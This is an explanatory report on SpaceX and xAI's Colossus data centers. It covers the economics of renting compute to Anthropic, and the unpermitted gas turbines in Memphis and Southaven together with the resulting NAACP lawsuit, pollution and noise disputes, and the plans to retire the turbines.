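Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* presents the Anthropic deal as evidence that the data centers are valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. Anthropic's $15 billion a year is nearly as much as SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses together took in during 2025. On this view, SpaceX is good at building data centers quickly and can sell that advantage to companies with better models.

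But Morningstar also describes the deal as a way to make money from idle capacity. It argues that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent Grok's training servers to. SpaceX had about 1.9 million subscribers to its Grok plans in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier but still few for the amount of hardware. It then rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk expected to use only about a tenth of SpaceX's computing power to train Grok.

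The surplus of computing power seems to have been recent. Spending on cloud computing was one of the main reasons the AI segment's losses grew in 2025 and again in the first quarter of 2026, so xAI was still paying other companies for computing power shortly before SpaceX began renting out its own. Some of that spending may have come from earlier commitments, but the surplus more likely appeared in the spring of 2026, when Colossus 2 roughly doubled in size.

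Grok probably could not have used all of this new capacity, so the skeptics are right that the renting began with spare capacity. But by the autumn of 2026, SpaceX was building data centers in order to rent them out. Its quarterly AI investment had more than doubled between the first and third quarters, and it had signed further cloud agreements and prepared more capacity for outside customers.

### Does Colossus 2 pay for itself in a month?

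An early draft of SpaceX's registration statement, which the research firm PitchBook reviewed, gave the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters as $2.7 million per MW, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX left the number out of the public version. Morningstar compared that cost with Anthropic's rent and concluded that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month.

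The two clusters have 430 MW of compute power, so at $2.7 million per MW they cost $1.16 billion, slightly less than one month's rent. Morningstar says the payback would take 2.2 months at double the cost, but on these figures it would take 1.9 months.

However, the $2.7 million is a construction cost. In the public filing, SpaceX makes the same comparison with industry benchmarks for "data center construction costs". The figure can't include the chips, because spending all $1.16 billion on 220,000 GPUs would allow only about $5,300 each, far below the price of any recent Nvidia GPU, and leave nothing for the building.

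Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, when it had 946 MW of IT power. That is about $38 million per MW. Epoch's estimates give about the same cost per MW at every stage of construction, so Epoch probably calculated them from a standard rate rather than from SpaceX's actual bills.

As a separate check, SpaceX's accounts show that its AI segment spent $26.1 billion on capital projects between the start of 2024 and March 2026, by which time SpaceX had about 1 GW of computing hardware installed. That is about $26 million per MW across both sites. The average is lower partly because SpaceX had not yet paid for $2.7 billion of the infrastructure it had received, and perhaps because the older chips at Colossus 1 were cheaper. It is still almost ten times the construction cost.

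Chips and the equipment around them can explain the gap. If Epoch AI's estimate includes construction at the industry benchmark of about $11 million per MW, that leaves $27 million per MW for computing equipment, or about $58,000 per GPU, including its share of the servers and network. That is plausible for this generation. GPU depreciation also rose by $1.7 billion in 2025. With costs spread over five or six years, that increase implies xAI had $8 billion to $10 billion more in GPUs in use than the year before.

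The next table divides three measures of cost by Anthropic's rent. The last column assumes that running the site takes a quarter of the rent. Electricity would account for about 7% at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rest would pay for staff, repairs and other expenses. The figures exclude interest and tax.

| What the cost includes | Cost | Months of rent | Months after running costs |
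|---|---|---|---|
| First two clusters, construction only | $1.16 billion | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| First two clusters with chips (Epoch AI) | $18.6 billion | 15 | 20 |
| All of Colossus 2 in June 2026 (Epoch AI) | $35.8 billion | 29 | 38 |

These figures treat the whole rent as income from Colossus 2, although part of it pays for Colossus 1. They also leave out Google and other customers, whose payments would shorten the payback period. Counting both sites together avoids dividing the rent. At $26.1 billion for everything built there by March 2026, Anthropic's rent alone, minus running costs, would cover the cost in about 28 months.

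A realistic payback time is therefore two to three years, which would still be good for hardware that SpaceX expects to use for five or six. But if Anthropic decides to leave, it only has to pay three months' rent, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 cost. To recover the rest, SpaceX needs Anthropic to stay for most of the contract, or another customer to pay a similar price for chips that are by then several years old.

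## How are the sites powered, and why are the turbines disputed?

xAI built its own gas-fired power plants because the public grid couldn't supply Colossus as fast as the company could install chips. It ran dozens of the turbines without air permits, which officials in both Tennessee and Mississippi accepted because the machines were portable and temporary. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected that reasoning for the Mississippi plant, but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

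### Why the grid was not enough

The first site had only 8 MW of grid power in the summer of 2024. The TVA approved 150 MW in early November, two months after Musk said the cluster was online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. xAI couldn't use all of that power until it finished connecting a substation in 2025.

Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the energy-data firm Cleanview estimates AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. By that estimate, each month of delay to the first 210 MW cluster at Colossus 2 would have cost $175 million to $210 million in revenue.

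Musk has since invested in portable power on a larger scale. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, reports that he paid $1 billion for APR Energy, which owns a fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators, and that xAI planned to spend $375 million on Tesla Megapack batteries.

### How the turbines and batteries work together

A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. The shaft keeps a steady speed only while the fuel supply matches the electrical load. It slows when the load jumps, until the controls add fuel, and speeds up when the load drops. Any change in speed alters the frequency of the current, and a large one can trigger an automatic shutdown.

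AI training produces this kind of load because thousands of GPUs calculate and pause together. If a 210 MW cluster briefly halved its demand, the plant would be producing 105 MW too much, the full output of about four mid-sized portable turbines. A private plant has far fewer machines to absorb the change than a public grid, which spreads it across heavy generators throughout a region. Repeated swings also wear out the plant's machines.

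Batteries can switch between charging and discharging much faster than a turbine can change its fuel supply. They store surplus power when the GPUs pause and release it when the GPUs resume, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly constant. They can also cover a short outage. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports that Colossus 1 has 150 MW of Megapacks for backup and periods of high demand, equal to the capacity of its grid connection. The site still needs turbines or the grid to generate the energy that the batteries store.

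### The Memphis turbines

Shelby County's health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that portable turbines could run in one place for up to 364 days without a permit. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial images showing as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1, though xAI had applied for a permit for 15.

The law center argued that the exemption was meant for small movable engines and couldn't cover a power plant. In June 2025, on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, it sent xAI the legal notice that the Clean Air Act requires before most lawsuits by private groups. In July the county granted the permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. Opponents appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot.

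Colossus 1 still seems to depend on those turbines. Voltgrid News reported that, as of August 2026, the local utility supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined. Even if Colossus 1 received all of it, the grid and the permitted turbines together could provide only about 407 MW, roughly the lower end of what the site needs at peak.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the theory behind the exemption in January 2026. Its new rule for combustion turbines made clear that being portable doesn't make a turbine a "nonroad engine," so operators need permits. By then xAI was relying on a similar exemption for a much larger plant in Mississippi.

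### From 27 turbines to 69

The first buildings of Colossus 2 are in Memphis, but most of their electricity comes from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the power plant site there in July 2025. Later that month the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no air permit for "mobile" and "temporary" turbines. The turbines counted as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would run for less than 12 months.

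| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 | 39 MW |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 400 MW |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | at least 495 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | not reported |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) documents the first three turbine counts with aerial images and emails from xAI's consultants. The NAACP gave the May figure in a later filing, and the July figures come from state regulators. The later turbines were larger, averaging about 30 MW each, compared with 18 MW for the first 27.

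xAI had publicly acknowledged 27 turbines in January. In July, Reuters found 59 in correspondence between regulators and the company's representatives, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported. But xAI had not necessarily hidden the others from the state. The department said in May that xAI didn't have to notify it when adding turbines, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. Asked whether there was any limit on the number, it said it was "evaluating the situation".

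xAI also applied for a permit to build a permanent plant in Southaven with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. More than 200 residents came to a hearing in February 2026 and none spoke in favor, the NAACP (2026) wrote in a letter of protest. The state's permit board approved the plant unanimously on March 10. It upheld the decision after a two-day hearing in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. That permit doesn't cover the 69 temporary turbines.

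### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. It asked the court to stop the turbines until the companies had permits, to order pollution controls and to impose penalties. In May, after xAI had installed more turbines, the NAACP asked for an immediate halt while the case continued.

The two sides agree that the temporary turbines have no air permits, but they dispute whether the law requires them. Mississippi's federally approved air plan exempts mobile sources, but the NAACP argues that the term covers only vehicles and machines that pollute while moving, such as trucks and trains. Federal standards classify a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The larger units weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act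 Citizen Suits*. The NAACP also argues that the Mississippi plan has no exemption for temporary equipment.

xAI's best argument is that it asked the state first and did what the state told it. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the department had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but ruled on October 30 that the court wasn't bound by it, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. She found that the plant was not a mobile source and refused to dismiss the case. xAI's reliance on the state could still reduce any penalty, because courts can take a company's good faith into account.

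In June, the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed, arguing that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job and that shutting down Colossus 2's power would threaten national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn statement that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. xAI later told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

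The Pentagon may well need Grok, but it doesn't necessarily need every turbine in Southaven. SpaceX rents out much of its computing power and could probably give Grok priority if it had to cut back.

Brown didn't have to settle that question. On October 19 she ruled that the government could join the case but had no power under the Clean Air Act to end it over the NAACP's objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The appeals court had also refused to pause the case.

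If xAI loses, an order to stop running the turbines may matter more than the fines, because losing the power for Colossus 2 could put much of Anthropic's rent at risk. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation from August 1, 2025 until the October 30, 2026 ruling could cost up to about $57 million, which is less than a day and a half of that rent. The total could be many times higher if the court counted each turbine separately.

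### How much pollution?

How much the turbines pollute and how that affects people nearby are disputed. The main concern is nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The turbines also emit fine particles, which can harm the heart and lungs, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The table compares the NAACP's estimates for the first 27 Southaven turbines with the limits in the Memphis permit.

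| Tons per year | 27 turbines in Southaven (NAACP estimate) | Threshold for a "major source" | 15 turbines in Memphis (permit limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,700 | 250 | 87 |
| Carbon monoxide | 580 | 250 | 94 |
| Particles | 180 | 250 | 73 |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | 10 | 9.8 |

The Southaven figures are the plant's potential to emit, roughly what it would release if every turbine ran at full power all year. Actual emissions were probably lower. A thermal image from October 31, 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, and the plant's capacity in January was well above what Colossus 2 then needed. But the law uses potential emissions to decide which permits a plant needs, and the NAACP's estimate for nitrogen oxides is almost seven times the threshold.

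Per megawatt of capacity, the Southaven estimate for nitrogen oxides is about ten times the Memphis limit, largely because of differences in equipment. The best common control, selective catalytic reduction, mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 27 Southaven turbines had it, according to the NAACP. The other 13 were larger and used water injection, which cools the flame so that less of the pollutant forms.

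No comparable estimate covers all 69 turbines. At the same rate per megawatt, they could emit about 6,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the actual figure depends on the later units' emission controls. SpaceXAI says it is adding new controls to the mobile turbines, and it agreed in July to monitor emissions (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*). Data from the exhaust stacks would be much better evidence than either side's estimates.

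### What people nearby breathe and hear

Measurements of the surrounding air are less conclusive. The City of Memphis commissioned tests at three locations on two days in June 2025, and the tests found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone forms when nitrogen oxides react with other gases in sunlight, often hours later and miles downwind, so a short test near the turbines could miss much of their effect.

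Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels in the area immediately around Colossus 1 were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. But peaks can depend on a few days of unusual weather, and satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, not just the part people breathe.

SpaceXAI says its monitoring shows that air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The NAACP says public monitors in Memphis and neighboring DeSoto County, where Southaven is, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The two statements may refer to different pollutants or places. The region had high ozone before the turbines arrived, so the readings can't show how much xAI added. But the high ozone makes any additional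 nitrogen oxides more of a concern.

The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of people living within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black. Linking the turbines to cases of asthma or heart disease would require years of health records and a way to separate their pollution from that of traffic and other industry. The evidence so far supports serious concern about added risk but doesn't show how many people have become ill.

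The noise is easier to connect to the plant. Residents told Gaffney that they hear it inside their homes and that it keeps children awake. She compared it to a plane that never finishes taking off. One NAACP member who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs at night. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the noise. The company says it is also installing silencers and quieter turbines. Residents have sued separately over the noise.

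### The case for the data centers

Supporters in local and state government argue that Colossus brings money to an area that needs it. Memphis has committed a quarter of its property tax revenue from xAI to neighborhoods within five miles of the site. xAI is planning another data center in Mississippi as part of a $20 billion project. Construction creates jobs, though a finished data center employs few people for its cost. Tax revenue is probably the more lasting benefit, but most of it stays in the state that collects it, so it doesn't reach everyone who lives with noise and exhaust from across the state line.

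xAI has also promised to reduce its use of drinking water. It broke ground in August 2025 on an $80 million plant in Memphis to recycle wastewater for cooling. This matters more now that Colossus 1 relies on cooling towers, which evaporate water.

SpaceXAI's construction in Southaven has caused a separate dispute with the state. Regulators say the company could owe $6.1 million for alleged water permit violations, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). They are seeking $25,000 a day, so the total corresponds to 244 days. The company wants to resolve the allegations in a single settlement, Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (2026).

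### Replacing the temporary turbines

On July 30, 2026, SpaceXAI and Mississippi's regulator agreed on a schedule for retiring all 69 temporary turbines. The first were due to stop on August 18. Most must stop by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. Rozier reports that 13 may run beyond their original 12 months, three of them by up to five months, because of delivery delays for the permanent turbines.

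The Southern Environmental Law Center called this a reversal of the promise to run the turbines for only a year. But the state had applied the limit to each turbine separately, so xAI could have kept the plant running longer by bringing in new ones. Under the agreed schedule, the temporary plant will have operated for almost two years in all.

SpaceXAI has started installing permitted replacements. By early November, eight converted jet engines were generating power at the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. Their state permits allow a 25% higher limit for volatile organic compounds, another ingredient of smog. The law center has challenged the state's approval. The TM2500, a common type of portable turbine already at the site, is also based on an aircraft engine.

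The grid now also supplies some of the power. After Musk announced the high-voltage connection to Colossus 2, the TVA welcomed SpaceX in a public post that mentioned large batteries at the site. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the site was drawing power from the TVA. The TVA has not confirmed Musk's figure of almost 1 GW. In August, its board approved a request for "more than 100 MW".

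SpaceXAI is responsible for building the connection's lines and transformers, and it will pay a new rate for large data centers that is 10% higher than before, according to Voltgrid News. That supports its claim that it pays for its own grid upgrades. But the TVA may also need more power plants to serve the site, and it has not explained how it will divide the cost of those plants between SpaceXAI and other customers.

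The amount of grid power will largely determine whether SpaceXAI can retire the temporary turbines without slowing Colossus 2. The permanent plant's 1.2 GW would roughly match what the whole site needed in June 2026, with no spare capacity to cover repairs, and Epoch AI's projection for February 2027 implies a need of about 2 GW. SpaceXAI could just meet that demand if the TVA supplied nearly another gigawatt, but if the TVA supplied only a little more than 100 MW, SpaceXAI would have to find another source of power or leave some chips idle.
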